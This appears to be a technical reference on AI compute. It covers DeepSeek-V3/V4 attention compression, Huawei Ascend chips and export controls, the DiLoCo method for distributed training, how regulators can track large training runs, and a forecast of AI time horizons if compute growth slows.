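Latent attention saves memory. A transformer layer has many attention units, called heads, which normally have their own keys and values. Llama 3.1 405B saves space by letting groups of heads share them. V3 instead compresses the information for all heads into one short list of numbers, c, and stores only that. Multiplying c by trained matrices would recover the key and value for each head:

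key = W_K c, value = W_V c

The model doesn't have to reconstruct the keys during decode. Comparing a query q with a key means calculating q · (W_K c), which equals (W_Kᵀq) · c, so the chip can transform the query once and compare it directly with every stored list. Similarly, it can add up the lists before multiplying by W_V.

V3 stores 512 numbers for c and another 64 for the token's position. With 61 layers and two bytes per number, this comes to

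61 × (512 + 64) × 2 bytes = 70,272 bytes per token,

or about 70 KB, compared with 516 KB for Llama 405B. A conversation of 128,000 tokens takes up 9 gigabytes instead of 66.

Latent attention also does more arithmetic with each byte it reads, because all 128 heads use the same list. Given the dimensions above, V3 performs about 240 operations per byte of cache during decode, while Llama 405B performs 16. The H800 can perform about 296 operations in the time it takes to fetch a byte, so V3's attention makes good use of both the chip's memory bandwidth and its arithmetic units. The H20 can perform only 37 in that time, so its arithmetic speed would limit the same calculation.

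V3's mixture-of-experts design reduces the computation needed for each token. In most layers, a small router network scores 256 experts for each token and sends the token to the eight with the highest scores, while one more expert processes every token. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. Zhao and colleagues put the computation needed to train it at 250 billion FLOP per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Llama 405B.

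DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Running at 35% of their peak 16-bit speed, 2,048 H800s would need about 60 days. A model that used as much computation per token as Llama 405B would need more than a year and a half to train on the same number of tokens with the same chips. These figures cover only the final training run, not the computing DeepSeek needed for earlier experiments.

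V3 performs most of its matrix multiplications in eight bits, which doubles the H800's peak arithmetic rate. As in NVFP4, blocks of numbers share a scale, but V3 uses larger blocks, in strips of 128 activations and 128 × 128 squares of weights. Hopper's tensor cores add up eight-bit products too imprecisely for long sums, so DeepSeek regularly moved partial sums out of them into 32-bit storage.

### The cost of slow links

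V3's experts are on different GPUs, so each layer has to send every token to its experts and collect the results. V3 limits this traffic by choosing each token's experts from at most four servers. A token then crosses the slower network between servers at most once per server, and the faster links inside each server carry it to the right GPUs.

Zhao and colleagues calculate how fast such a model could decode if communication were the only limit. Each chip holds one expert and handles 32 tokens at a time. A token is a list of about 7,000 numbers, which travel to nine experts at one byte each and return at two bytes each. Over a network that carries 50 gigabytes per second, this takes

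(1 + 2) × 32 × 9 × 7,000 bytes ÷ 50 gigabytes per second ≈ 121 microseconds.

The system alternates between two batches, so that one computes while the other communicates. Each layer therefore takes two of these compute-and-communicate periods, or 242 microseconds, and 61 layers take 14.76 milliseconds, which limits each user to about 67 tokens per second.

Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, whose links carry 900 gigabytes per second in each direction, would cut the time per token to 0.82 milliseconds and raise the limit to about 1,200 tokens per second. Zhao and colleagues stress that nobody has tested this figure. Calculation and memory access would probably become the bottleneck long before speeds reached that limit.

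Export controls explain only part of the 18-fold difference. The slow case uses ordinary InfiniBand network cards, which many American H100 clusters also had. The controls slowed the H800's links inside each server, but they affect V3's successors more by keeping Chinese companies from buying systems like the NVL72.

### Compressed attention in DeepSeek-V4

DeepSeek released V4 in two sizes in April 2026. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them per token, while V4-Flash has 284 billion and uses 13 billion. Both accept a million tokens of text, enough for an agent to keep a long record of its work. Pretraining V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP (estimated as 6 × active parameters × tokens), roughly half the estimate for GPT-4.

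At a million tokens, even V3's compact cache would take up 70 gigabytes. Latent attention makes the entry for each token smaller, and V4 also reduces the number of entries. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes two methods:

- Compressed sparse attention merges every four tokens into one entry. A small, cheap network called the indexer then scores all entries, and the main attention calculation reads only those with the highest scores.
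- Heavily compressed attention merges every 128 tokens into one entry and reads all of them, since so few remain.

An entry is a weighted average of its tokens, and the model learns during training how to set the weights. Heavily compressed attention combines 128 tokens into each entry. With equal weights, each token would contribute 1/128, but the model can give an important name or number much more weight. Compressed sparse attention also draws on the four tokens before each group, which softens the boundaries between groups. Both methods keep the most recent tokens uncompressed, because these usually matter most for predicting the next word.

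According to Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the first two of V4-Pro's 61 layers use heavy compression, and the rest alternate between heavy and lighter compression. For a million tokens, a layer with lighter compression stores 250,000 entries, and one with heavy compression stores about 7,800. The average across all layers is about one entry for every eight tokens. Most numbers in an entry take up only eight bits.

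DeepSeek estimates that, with a context of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of the FLOP per generated token and 10% of the KV cache that its predecessor, V3.2, needs. V4-Pro's cache is about 2% of the size it would be under a common design, like Llama's, that stores eight shared sets of keys and values in 16 bits. With 61 layers, that design would need about 250 gigabytes for a million tokens, so V4-Pro needs about 5 gigabytes.

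The 27% figure partly reflects shorter number formats, because DeepSeek counts all operations in eight-bit equivalents. The saving also depends on the length of the text. V4-Pro uses a third more parameters per token than V3.2, so it may need more computation than V3.2 for a short chat.

Compression loses some detail. In a test that asks a model to find one of eight similar items in a long text, V4-Pro scores above 0.82 up to 256,000 tokens but only 0.59 at a million, according to Hugging Face. An agent could still work with a million tokens of history, but it would sometimes miss early details.

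DeepSeek has continued in this direction with a September model that uses a revised form of compressed sparse attention in 38 of its 40 layers (*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, 2026).

### Huawei's Ascend 950

Huawei sells the Ascend 950 in two versions. Both use the same pair of dies but different memory, according to Shan, Quilici and Chen's *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (2026). The 950PR is cheaper and meant for prefill, while the 950DT is for decode and training. The table compares the 950DT with two Nvidia chips, using the manufacturers' peak figures. The 950DT's memory and link figures come from *Следующее поколение DeepSeek будут обучать на китайских ускорителях Huawei Ascend* (2026), and its arithmetic rate comes from MegaObzor's *У Huawei заказали 160 тысяч ускорителей Ascend 950DT*.

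| | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia H200 | Nvidia Blackwell Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-bit arithmetic (10¹⁵ FLOP/s) | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 144 | 141 | 288 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 4 | 4.8 | 8 |
| Links to other chips (terabytes per second) | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Operations per byte of memory at peak | 250 | 410 | 625 |

Blackwell Ultra has five times the 950DT's arithmetic rate but only twice its memory capacity and bandwidth, and Blackwell Ultra's links are slightly slower. The 950DT should therefore be much more competitive with it in decode than in pretraining. The 950PR performs four-bit arithmetic at 1.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s but has a memory bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes per second, which is enough for prefill.

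Huawei can partly make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. According to Expansión's *DeepSeek y Huawei se alían para reducir la dependencia de Nvidia* (2026), Huawei worked with DeepSeek on a system of 128 Ascend 950 chips. If these are the 950DT version, the system has about 90% of the memory capacity and memory bandwidth of 72 Nvidia Blackwell Ultra chips, but 36% of their eight-bit computing throughput.

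V4 suits this balance. Its technical report calculates how fast links must be for data transfers to finish while the chip is computing. For each token sent to an expert, the chip performs 6hd operations and transfers 3h bytes, where h is the length of the token's list of numbers and d is the width of the expert. That is 2d, or 6,144, operations per byte. A 950DT would need links of about 160 gigabytes per second, a small fraction of what it has. An H800 can perform twice as many operations per second and would need over 320 gigabytes per second, more than six times what the network cards in V3's cluster could carry.

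DeepSeek tested the program that overlaps communication with calculation on both Nvidia and Ascend chips. It ran 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as versions without the overlap, and up to 1.96 times as fast when a quick response mattered most. These results show that the method works on Ascend, but they don't measure how fast Ascend is compared with Nvidia.

Independent measurements are scarce. In June, Shan and colleagues had performance figures for V4 on Ascend but had not yet published their comparison with Nvidia's H200 and B200. They found that only Nvidia's and Huawei's software was ready to run V4 on the day of its release. AMD's MI355X initially produced just one or two tokens per second for each user, but engineers improved its software's performance more than a hundredfold within a month. When V3 came out, only Nvidia's software worked immediately.

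In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) measured how long a 950PR takes to read data when each read must wait for the previous one. The delay was 134 nanoseconds with up to 18 parallel blocks of work and 182 with 56, but jumped to 391 with 64. The jump suggests that this chip has 56 vector cores, which handle work such as softmax, and that further blocks wait for a second round. Such tests help programmers divide work among the cores, but do not measure how many tokens the chip can produce.

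### The reported order for 160,000 chips

MegaObzor reports that DeepSeek has ordered 160,000 Huawei 950DT chips for inference at a single data centre. The report places the data centre in Mongolia, which probably means Inner Mongolia, a region of China. Neither the order nor a delivery date is certain.

The chips would have a combined eight-bit peak of 160 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, equal to that of 32,000 Blackwell Ultras. Their memory bandwidth would equal that of 80,000, which is why they are better used for inference. If they reached 30% of their peak in training, they could repeat V4-Pro's pretraining in less than three days and complete the illustrative run of 7.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP from the start of this reference in about six months.

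The 600,000 H200s held in Hong Kong have more than seven times the arithmetic throughput and 4.5 times the memory bandwidth of the whole Huawei order. China could therefore add computing power far faster by letting those chips in than by waiting for Huawei to deliver.

### Chip yields and Chinese memory

SMIC, China's largest foundry, makes advanced dies for Huawei. It has no EUV machines because the Dutch government does not let ASML export them to China. It has to use repeated exposures with older machines instead, even though this causes more defects.

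Larger dies are more likely to contain a defect. In a simple model, the share of dies without a defect is e^(−DA), where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the die's area. If a wafer holds 95 dies of 6 square centimetres each, 55% of them work at 0.1 defects per square centimetre, but only 17% work at 0.3. The two-die chips for DeepSeek's order would then require about 6,000 wafers at the lower defect density and 20,000 at the higher one. These numbers are hypothetical, since SMIC doesn't publish its yields.

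Huawei can still use many imperfect dies by switching off the faulty parts. Shan and Patel found many variants of the Ascend 950 that differ in core count, memory capacity and cache size. They explain that only a fraction of the dies and memory stacks meet the target, so Huawei sorts both and combines weaker dies with weaker memory. Nvidia sorts only its processor dies. Huawei's sorting of memory suggests that good memory is scarce too, although some variants may exist only for testing.

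Huawei uses its own HBM in the 950DT. The December 2024 rule prevents SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron from selling HBM to Chinese chipmakers. DeepSeek's order would need 23 million gigabytes of HBM, about 8% of the memory in a million Blackwell Ultras. A new manufacturer would probably produce more defective stacks than an established one. If each layer has a 95% chance of working instead of 98%, the share of good 12-layer stacks falls from 78% to 54%.

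V4's compressed cache lets this memory hold more conversations. With four-bit experts, V4-Pro's weights take up somewhat more than 800 gigabytes, or the memory of about six 950DTs. A group of 16 chips would have around 1,400 gigabytes left, enough for about 280 conversations of a million tokens at 5 gigabytes each. With V3.2's cache, which is ten times as large, only 28 would fit. These figures are a best case, because the chips also need memory for intermediate results and duplicate copies of some weights.

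### What Huawei chips have trained

Many pages say that DeepSeek trained V4 on Huawei chips, but they often confuse three different uses.

Shan and colleagues report that Huawei's Ascend chips have handled part of DeepSeek's official V4 service since the day of release, and that DeepSeek designed V4 partly for inference on them.

In June 2026, a team that included Huawei and three Shenzhen research institutions said it had completed post-training of V4-Pro on a cluster of at least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs, an older chip. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) cites a Shenzhen government social media post saying that the training updated all of the model's parameters. DeepSeek is not among the named partners, and V4 had already been out for six weeks. The project therefore shows that Ascend chips can be used to post-train a model of this size, but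 not that DeepSeek used them to make the version it released.

There is no good evidence that DeepSeek pretrained V4 on Huawei chips. *Следующее поколение DeepSeek будут обучать на китайских ускорителях Huawei Ascend* says that DeepSeek has used Chinese chips mainly for inference and that V5 would be its first large model pretrained on Huawei's Ascend chips. This suggests, though only indirectly, that DeepSeek pretrained V4 on Nvidia chips.

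DeepSeek's reported plan to train V5 on Huawei chips is also unconfirmed. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) traces it to a 3 November report in the Chinese financial newspaper *STAR Market Daily*, which cites industry sources. According to Li's *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (2026), DeepSeek would train the model mainly on the Ascend 950, with 2027 as the target.

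However, DeepSeek is preparing to use more Huawei hardware. On 30 September it released versions of several of its core programs for Huawei's Ascend chips, including those for matrix multiplication, attention and communication between experts. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2028 or even 2027.

Pretraining would still be much harder than anything Ascend chips have done for DeepSeek so far. An operator running inference can restart a faulty server while the others continue, but pretraining requires thousands of chips to exchange gradients at every step for weeks. One failed chip can therefore stop them all, and a small numerical error can spoil the model without an obvious warning. Pretraining also depends most on arithmetic, where the Ascend is weak.

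### Do the controls slow China down?

Supporters of the controls argue that Chinese developers have less computing power because of them, even if their models are efficient. Shan and Patel write that DeepSeek can't buy the compute it needs. DeepSeek itself reports that V4-Pro is about three to six months behind the best models in reasoning, though the gap may have other causes too.

Efficient design does not remove this disadvantage, because DeepSeek publishes its methods. An American company with ten times as many chips can also use compressed attention, and then serve ten times as many users or train a larger model. The controls are also not the only reason for DeepSeek's efficiency, since high memory prices give every developer a reason to shrink the KV cache.

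The global chip shortage lowers the cost of the controls to the United States. The bank Jefferies estimated that the November rule could cost Nvidia $44–62 billion of data-centre revenue in 2027, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Kress replied that total revenue would not change, since other customers were waiting for the chips. If she is right, the controls mainly shift AI compute to buyers outside China and hardly reduce the world's total.

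Critics argue that the controls help China build a second supply chain. Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied for H200 sales to China, arguing that keeping American chipmakers out could help their Chinese competitors. Software is the best evidence for this view. DeepSeek's engineers had little reason to adapt their programs to Ascend while they could buy enough Nvidia chips, and every program they adapt makes it easier for other Chinese companies to switch. Large orders also give Huawei and its suppliers money and manufacturing experience, which should improve yields.

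China's treatment of the H200 weakens the case for selling it more chips. When the United States allowed sales, China held back most deliveries to encourage companies to buy Chinese processors. It would probably have kept supporting Huawei even if the United States had exported chips generously. Relaxing the controls might therefore give Chinese developers more compute for a few years without stopping China from building its own supply chain.

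The two kinds of control also work differently. Restrictions on finished accelerators create customers for Huawei, while restrictions on HBM and chipmaking tools limit how many chips Huawei can sell them. How long the shortage lasts depends mostly on the second kind. Suppose Chinese developers have 20% of the compute they would have without controls, and that this unrestricted amount would grow 2.25-fold a year. If their actual supply grew threefold a year, they would need

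ln 5 ÷ ln(3 ÷ 2.25) ≈ 5.6 years

to catch up. With fourfold growth they would need 2.8 years, and with 2.25-fold growth they never would.

For the next two or three years, the argument about quantity seems stronger. Huawei's best chip has half the arithmetic rate of the H200, which Nvidia introduced in 2023, and SMIC can't quickly replace the machines it can't buy. The outlook for 2030 is much less certain. A successful pretraining run for V5 would show that Huawei's chips and software are good enough, but China would still have to make far more of the chips. Production figures for good dies and HBM stacks would be more informative about that than another model release.

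## DiLoCo and training across distant data centres

DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", is a method for training one model at several sites with slow links between them. Google DeepMind researchers introduced it in 2023. A large training run normally needs all its chips in one place or at sites joined by very fast connections, and few places have enough electricity for the largest runs. With DiLoCo, a developer can divide the run among smaller sites that exchange data perhaps a hundred times less often than usual.

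### Why ordinary training needs fast links

Developers normally divide each batch of text among many copies of the model, a technique called data parallelism. Each copy computes a gradient, which indicates how to change every parameter to predict its own texts better. The copies then average their gradients and all make the same change. Without averaging, the developer would end up with many different models, each trained on a small part of the data. The copies therefore exchange gradients at every step, so the fastest chips have to wait for the slowest.

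A gradient has one number for each parameter. For a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, that makes 2 terabytes. If two sites train the model together and each step takes five seconds, the link between them has to carry

2 terabytes ÷ 5 seconds = 3,200 gigabits per second

in each direction. A single rack of 72 Nvidia GPUs has network ports for nine times as much, but between distant cities this rate requires dedicated fibre.

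### Power at a single site

In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* projected that training clusters would reach 10 gigawatts by the end of the decade if trends continued. No American power plant is that large. The head of NextEra, the largest US utility, has said some sites could easily support one gigawatt but five would "take some work".

Connecting to the grid is also slow. Requests for 200 megawatts or more take over 55 months to process, and utilities hesitate to build lines for a customer that might go bankrupt. Even the strongest American transmission corridors carry only 6 to 7 gigawatts over long distances. Some developers generate their own power on site, but Epoch AI knew of no plan to generate more than a gigawatt this way. SemiAnalysis also cites permits and construction times as obstacles, and reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic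 are extending their training from one campus to several.

### How DiLoCo works

DiLoCo has two optimisers, an inner one at each site and an outer one that combines the sites' work. A round goes as follows:

1. Every site starts with the same parameters, θ, and trains on its own share of the data for H steps, usually with AdamW.
2. Each site subtracts its new parameters from θ and sends only the difference.
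3. The sites average these differences. The average, Δ, serves as a gradient for the whole round.
4. The outer optimiser updates the shared parameters, and every site starts the next round from the result.

The outer optimiser uses Nesterov momentum, which keeps a running total, v, of the differences from earlier rounds:

v ← 0.9v + Δ

θ ← θ − η(Δ + 0.9v)

Here η is the outer learning rate. Suppose one parameter starts at 1.00 and ends the round at 0.90 at one site and 0.94 at the other. The differences are 0.10 and 0.06, so Δ is 0.08, and plain averaging would set the parameter to 0.92. If v was 0.10 from earlier rounds, it becomes 0.17. With η = 0.4, the parameter moves by 0.4 × (0.08 + 0.153) ≈ 0.093, to about 0.907. It moves further than it would under plain averaging because earlier rounds changed it in the same direction. When rounds change a parameter in opposite directions, the changes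 largely cancel out.

For the trillion-parameter model, 100 steps of ordinary training send 200 terabytes in each direction. DiLoCo with H = 100 sends 2 terabytes, which cuts the average rate from 3,200 gigabits per second to 32. However, the basic version sends everything at once while the chips wait. On a link that carries 32 gigabits per second, they would train for 500 seconds and then sit idle for another 500.

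### From the first experiment to scaling studies

The original experiment was tiny by current standards. In *DiLoCo*, Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) first trained a 150-million-parameter model normally for 24,000 steps, then continued with eight workers that synchronised every 500 steps. The model reached a perplexity (another way of expressing the loss, where lower is better) of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary training with the same compute and running time. Ordinary training with small batches and eight times as many steps reached 14.72, but took eight times as long. The method uses momentum in its outer optimiser because plain averaging worked poorly.

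The main worry was that the copies would drift too far apart in larger models. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) tested this with models of up to 10 billion parameters, synchronising the copies every 30 steps. The table gives the loss relative to ordinary training on the same number of tokens.

| Parameters | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
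|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | −0.18% | +0.18% | not tested |
| 10 billion | −0.19% | +0.29% | not tested |

DiLoCo's penalty shrinks as models grow, at least up to 2.4 billion parameters. With four copies of the model, the penalty was slightly larger at 10 billion parameters than at 4 billion. The researchers tuned the smaller models thoroughly but predicted the settings for the two largest, so this difference may mean little.

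DiLoCo's advantage with two copies of the model comes from its outer momentum step, not from splitting up the work. Charles and colleagues also ran it with a single copy, where the outer step is the only change, and this too beat ordinary training. At 10 billion parameters, one copy and two copies reached the same loss, and four copies were about 0.5% worse. The outer step therefore brings a small gain, which gradually disappears as training is split across more copies.

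### Streaming and asynchronous versions

*Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) addresses the idle time by sending a few layers at a time, in a fixed rotation, while the chips keep training. The method also shortens each number in the differences to four bits. Training the trillion-parameter model would then mean sending 0.5 terabytes per round, or a steady 8 gigabits per second.

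The longest test in "Streaming DiLoCo with Overlapping Communication" trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 250 billion tokens, using two copies of the model. It reached the same loss as ordinary training, 2.45, but the copies exchanged only 11 terabytes of data instead of 4,418. On a 1-gigabit link, the estimated training time is just under nine hours, compared with about 46 days for ordinary training.

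The streaming version also needs less HBM. Basic DiLoCo stores the shared parameters and the momentum in addition to what ordinary training stores. This increases memory use by about two-thirds, which is expensive during an HBM shortage. Streaming DiLoCo can keep most of this extra data in the servers' ordinary memory and fetch a few layers as needed. For a 100-billion-parameter model, it needs only about 2% more HBM.

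Both versions still require every site to keep pace with the others. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google, removes this requirement. Each group of chips, called a learner, trains at its own speed and sends pieces of its model to a central program, the syncer, which runs on ordinary processors. The syncer can proceed once one learner has reported, but it waits briefly for others if there is time. It gives more weight to learners that have processed more tokens. A learner that breaks down misses some updates and catches up when it returns.

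Google simulated a cluster of 1.2 million chips that each fail about once a year, so that one fails every 26 seconds. With eight learners, the cluster spent 88% of its time on useful training. Ordinary training reached 58% if it could continue without the failed chips. In its announcement, Google compares the 88% with 27%, the figure for ordinary training without that ability. For a 5-billion-parameter model, average scores on text benchmarks were almost equal, at 69.8 and 69.7. In further tests without failures, quality was also similar for ordinary models of up to 9 billion parameters and for small mixture-of-experts models.

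*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) loosens the procedure further by letting the copies remain slightly different after each exchange. This keeps the chips busier, but training can become unstable if the copies differ too much.

### The largest runs of 2025 and 2026

Google's main real-world test trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that the links carried 2 to 5 gigabits per second and that training finished more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronisation. That comparison favours DiLoCo, since nobody would choose to run conventional training over such slow links. The announcement does not give the model's loss.

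The largest well-documented run used the public internet. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model trained by contributors who could join and leave freely. A competitor, 0G Labs (2026), counts about 70 of them. The training method, SparseLoCo, combines DiLoCo with heavy compression. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) compares the model with INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model also trained over the internet on a trillion tokens. The larger model scored higher on all four benchmarks, as expected from its size. Its developers call it "broadly competitive" with similar models trained in one place, but they did not train an identical model on a single cluster, so the run does not show how much the slow links reduced quality.

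In a press release, 0G Labs claims the record with a 107-billion-parameter model that it says it trained in July 2025 over 1-gigabit connections. Parameter counts are a poor measure of a training run, because a large model may have been trained on few tokens. The company has begun a second run and promises to publish the weights.

### Why reinforcement learning spreads more easily

A chip that generates attempts for reinforcement learning needs a copy of the model but does not have to exchange gradients with other chips. An attempt of 10,000 tokens takes up about 40 kilobytes at four bytes per token, compared with 64 gigabytes for the gradient of a 32-billion-parameter model. A central cluster can collect the attempts, score them and compute the updates.

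New weights still have to reach the generating chips, but they can arrive late. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) explains that developers often let the generating copies fall two to five updates behind. A slow chip then produces fewer attempts without delaying the others, so old and new chips can work side by side. Chips that are good at decode, such as Nvidia's H20, are well suited to generating these attempts.

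Prime Intellect used this approach for INTELLECT-2, which further trained an existing 32-billion-parameter model on over 800 machines. The machines that generated attempts used four times as much compute as those that updated the model. The company returned to a centralised cluster for INTELLECT-3, the larger successor, which suggests that even a specialist in distributed training may prefer a single site when one is available.

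### Several sites with fast fibre

Large companies can also avoid DiLoCo's loss of quality by paying for faster links. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 among nearby data-centre buildings, and Nvidia tested a 340-billion-parameter model on two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. Both exchanged gradients at every step. According to *multicluster training*, OpenAI has confirmed that it used several clusters for GPT-4.5, and Microsoft claims that its network between AI data centres carries up to 400 terabits per second.

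Epoch AI worked out how far this could go. Its example is a 10-gigawatt run on 23 sites in the eastern United States, each near a gas power plant with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare, along 4,800 kilometres of fibre. The sites train a model with 72 trillion parameters in about 100 days. Each batch takes about five seconds to process, and the sites then exchange 144 terabytes of gradients over links of 6,000 terabits per second:

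144 terabytes × 8 ÷ 6,000 terabits per second ≈ 0.19 seconds

Signal travel through the fibre adds 0.024 seconds. Even if no training happened during the exchange, the run would take at most 5% longer. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the $90 billion Epoch AI allows for the buildings.

These links would have 15 times the capacity of Microsoft's whole network. Epoch AI concedes that these particular power plants probably could not supply so much power, and getting permits for fibre across several states would also take work. It therefore expects companies to build the largest single campuses they can and to combine distant sites only for runs of around 10 gigawatts or more. If Epoch AI's cost estimate is roughly right, rich developers don't need DiLoCo to save on fibre and have more to gain from its tolerance of failures and mixed hardware.

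### Training over the internet

Volunteers and small companies can't lay their own fibre. Epoch AI calculates that ordinary training of a model like DeepSeek-V3 would take 5,000 years at a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second. DiLoCo and compression make training over the internet possible, but quality falls as more participants join. Epoch AI interprets the scaling study as showing that going from one copy of the model to eight lowers quality as much as losing a third of the compute. Extending that trend to 10,000 copies, far more than anyone has tested, suggests they would need six times as much compute as a single cluster to reach the same quality.

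Memory is another obstacle, because each DiLoCo participant must hold the whole model. The company Pluralis avoids this by giving each machine only some of the layers. Fair Observer's *You Don’t Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), an opinion piece by an advocate of decentralised AI, reports that in June Pluralis trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way on thousands of different GPUs, including gaming cards.

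In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. The internet runs were still about 1,000 times smaller. Covenant-72B did not close the gap, since by the usual rule it used 6 × 72 billion parameters × 1 trillion tokens ≈ 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP, about 1/1,200 of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, a model from 2025.

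If both growth rates continued, training runs over the internet would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI considers the techniques good enough but doubts that anyone will assemble enough chips this decade. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, roughly the compute used to train GPT-4. A network with as much equipment as Bitcoin's, worth some $30 billion, could manage a frontier training run, but Bitcoin pays participants for running that equipment.

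### The same number of chips

DiLoCo allows a training run to use chips in distant data centres, but it does not increase the supply of chips. Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt run needs about 3.7 million GPUs whether they are at one site or 23, and TSMC and the memory makers have to produce them all.

DiLoCo can get more training out of existing chips. In Google's failure simulation, 1.2 million chips did about 1.5 times as much useful work with DiLoCo as with ordinary training. With 150,000 chips, closer to the size of current clusters, the gain was only 11%. Google also mixed two generations of TPU in one run without making the faster chips wait for the slower ones, and matched the quality of a run that did make them wait. In another test, Google used spare chips that were available only part of the time. Quadrupling the number of learners during those periods cut training time by 38%, compared with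 20% for ordinary training. In a chip shortage, however, the owner could often use those spare chips to serve customers instead.

### Rules that rely on large, visible clusters

Many proposals for regulating AI assume that governments can find the data centres where companies train frontier models. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) warns that a developer could split a run into parts that each fall below a legal threshold, which it calls "compute structuring", and that inspectors would find the run harder to detect and shut down. The benefits it identifies include less concentration of power in a few companies.

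The illustrative run from the start of this reference uses 100,000 chips, which draw about 193 megawatts in one place. If they were split evenly across 20 sites, each site would draw less than 10 megawatts and look much like an ordinary data centre. A customer could then easily avoid limits on the computing power of a single data centre, unless regulators added up all the sites it uses. Export controls could have the same problem.

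Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* takes a calmer view because multi-gigawatt sites are easy to track. The sites in Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt example, at 300 megawatts or more each, would also be hard to hide. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a database built from satellite images and permits, covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute with 86 sites. A government can also ask chipmakers and cloud companies for their records, since anyone who splits a run among 20 small sites still has to buy or rent 100,000 chips.

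For frontier models, the calmer view is more convincing for now, provided that regulators track who controls the chips as well as where they are. The warning applies more to models somewhat behind the frontier. If training runs over the internet kept growing 20-fold a year from Covenant-72B's level, they would reach GPT-4's training compute by about mid-2027. Regulators could then no longer rely on finding a large data centre to enforce a rule covering models trained with that much compute.

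## A forecast of AI progress if compute growth slows

Most forecasts of AI progress assume that compute will keep growing at its past rate. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) calculates that slower growth in compute after about 2028 could delay some milestones by four to seven years.

The forecast's measure of progress is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, the research organisation that devised the measure, tests models on tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It estimates how long each task takes a human expert, fits a curve relating a model's success to that time, and finds where the curve crosses 50% or 80%. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a two-hour task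 is one that a new employee or freelancer could finish in two hours, though someone who already knew the project might need much less time. Models do worse at messier work than at these well-specified tasks.

### From compute to time horizon

The model starts with two equations. In the first, the time horizon Y depends on effective compute:

Y = F(A × C)

C is training compute, A is algorithmic efficiency, and F can be any smooth function at this stage. The second equation describes how algorithms improve. Researchers find better methods by running experiments, which use an amount of compute E, and further improvements get harder to find as A rises:

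growth rate of A = k × E^λ ÷ A^β

Here k, λ and β are positive constants. The rest follows in four steps:

1. Suppose E grows steadily. If A grew too slowly, E^λ would outpace A^β and the growth of A would speed up. If A grew too fast, its growth would slow down. A therefore settles at a growth rate of λ/β times that of E. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that this adjustment takes only months.
2. The growth rate of effective compute is the growth rate of C plus that of A.
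3. If training and experiments each keep a constant share of research compute, C and E grow at the same rate. Effective compute then grows 1 + λ/β times as fast as research compute.
4. Between 2019 and 2025, both compute and the time horizon grew at steady rates. Under the model, that is possible only if a 1% rise in effective compute always raises the horizon by the same percentage, γ.

Together these steps give

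growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute.

Since γ, λ and β are constants, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon. These rates are logarithmic, so half of fourfold annual growth is twofold growth, or one doubling a year instead of two.

The paper estimates γ at 0.454 and cites an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With these values, if research compute grows fourfold a year, algorithmic efficiency grows 3.7-fold, effective compute 15-fold and the time horizon 3.4-fold, so the horizon doubles every 6.8 months. If compute only doubles each year, the horizon takes 13.6 months to double. The 6.8-month figure is close to the seven-month doubling that METR measured over 2019–2025.

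### The test on Llama and Qwen

If the model is right, time horizon plotted against training compute on logarithmic scales should form a straight line, as long as the training method stays the same. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family has models of several sizes, trained in nearly the same way.

They estimated most of the horizons from benchmark scores. For Llama, they also measured the horizon directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. They then fitted a line for each combination of model family and benchmark, using all 30 data points and letting the lines differ in height but not in slope. The shared slope explained 90.6% of the variation that remained after accounting for the differences in height (R² = 0.906).

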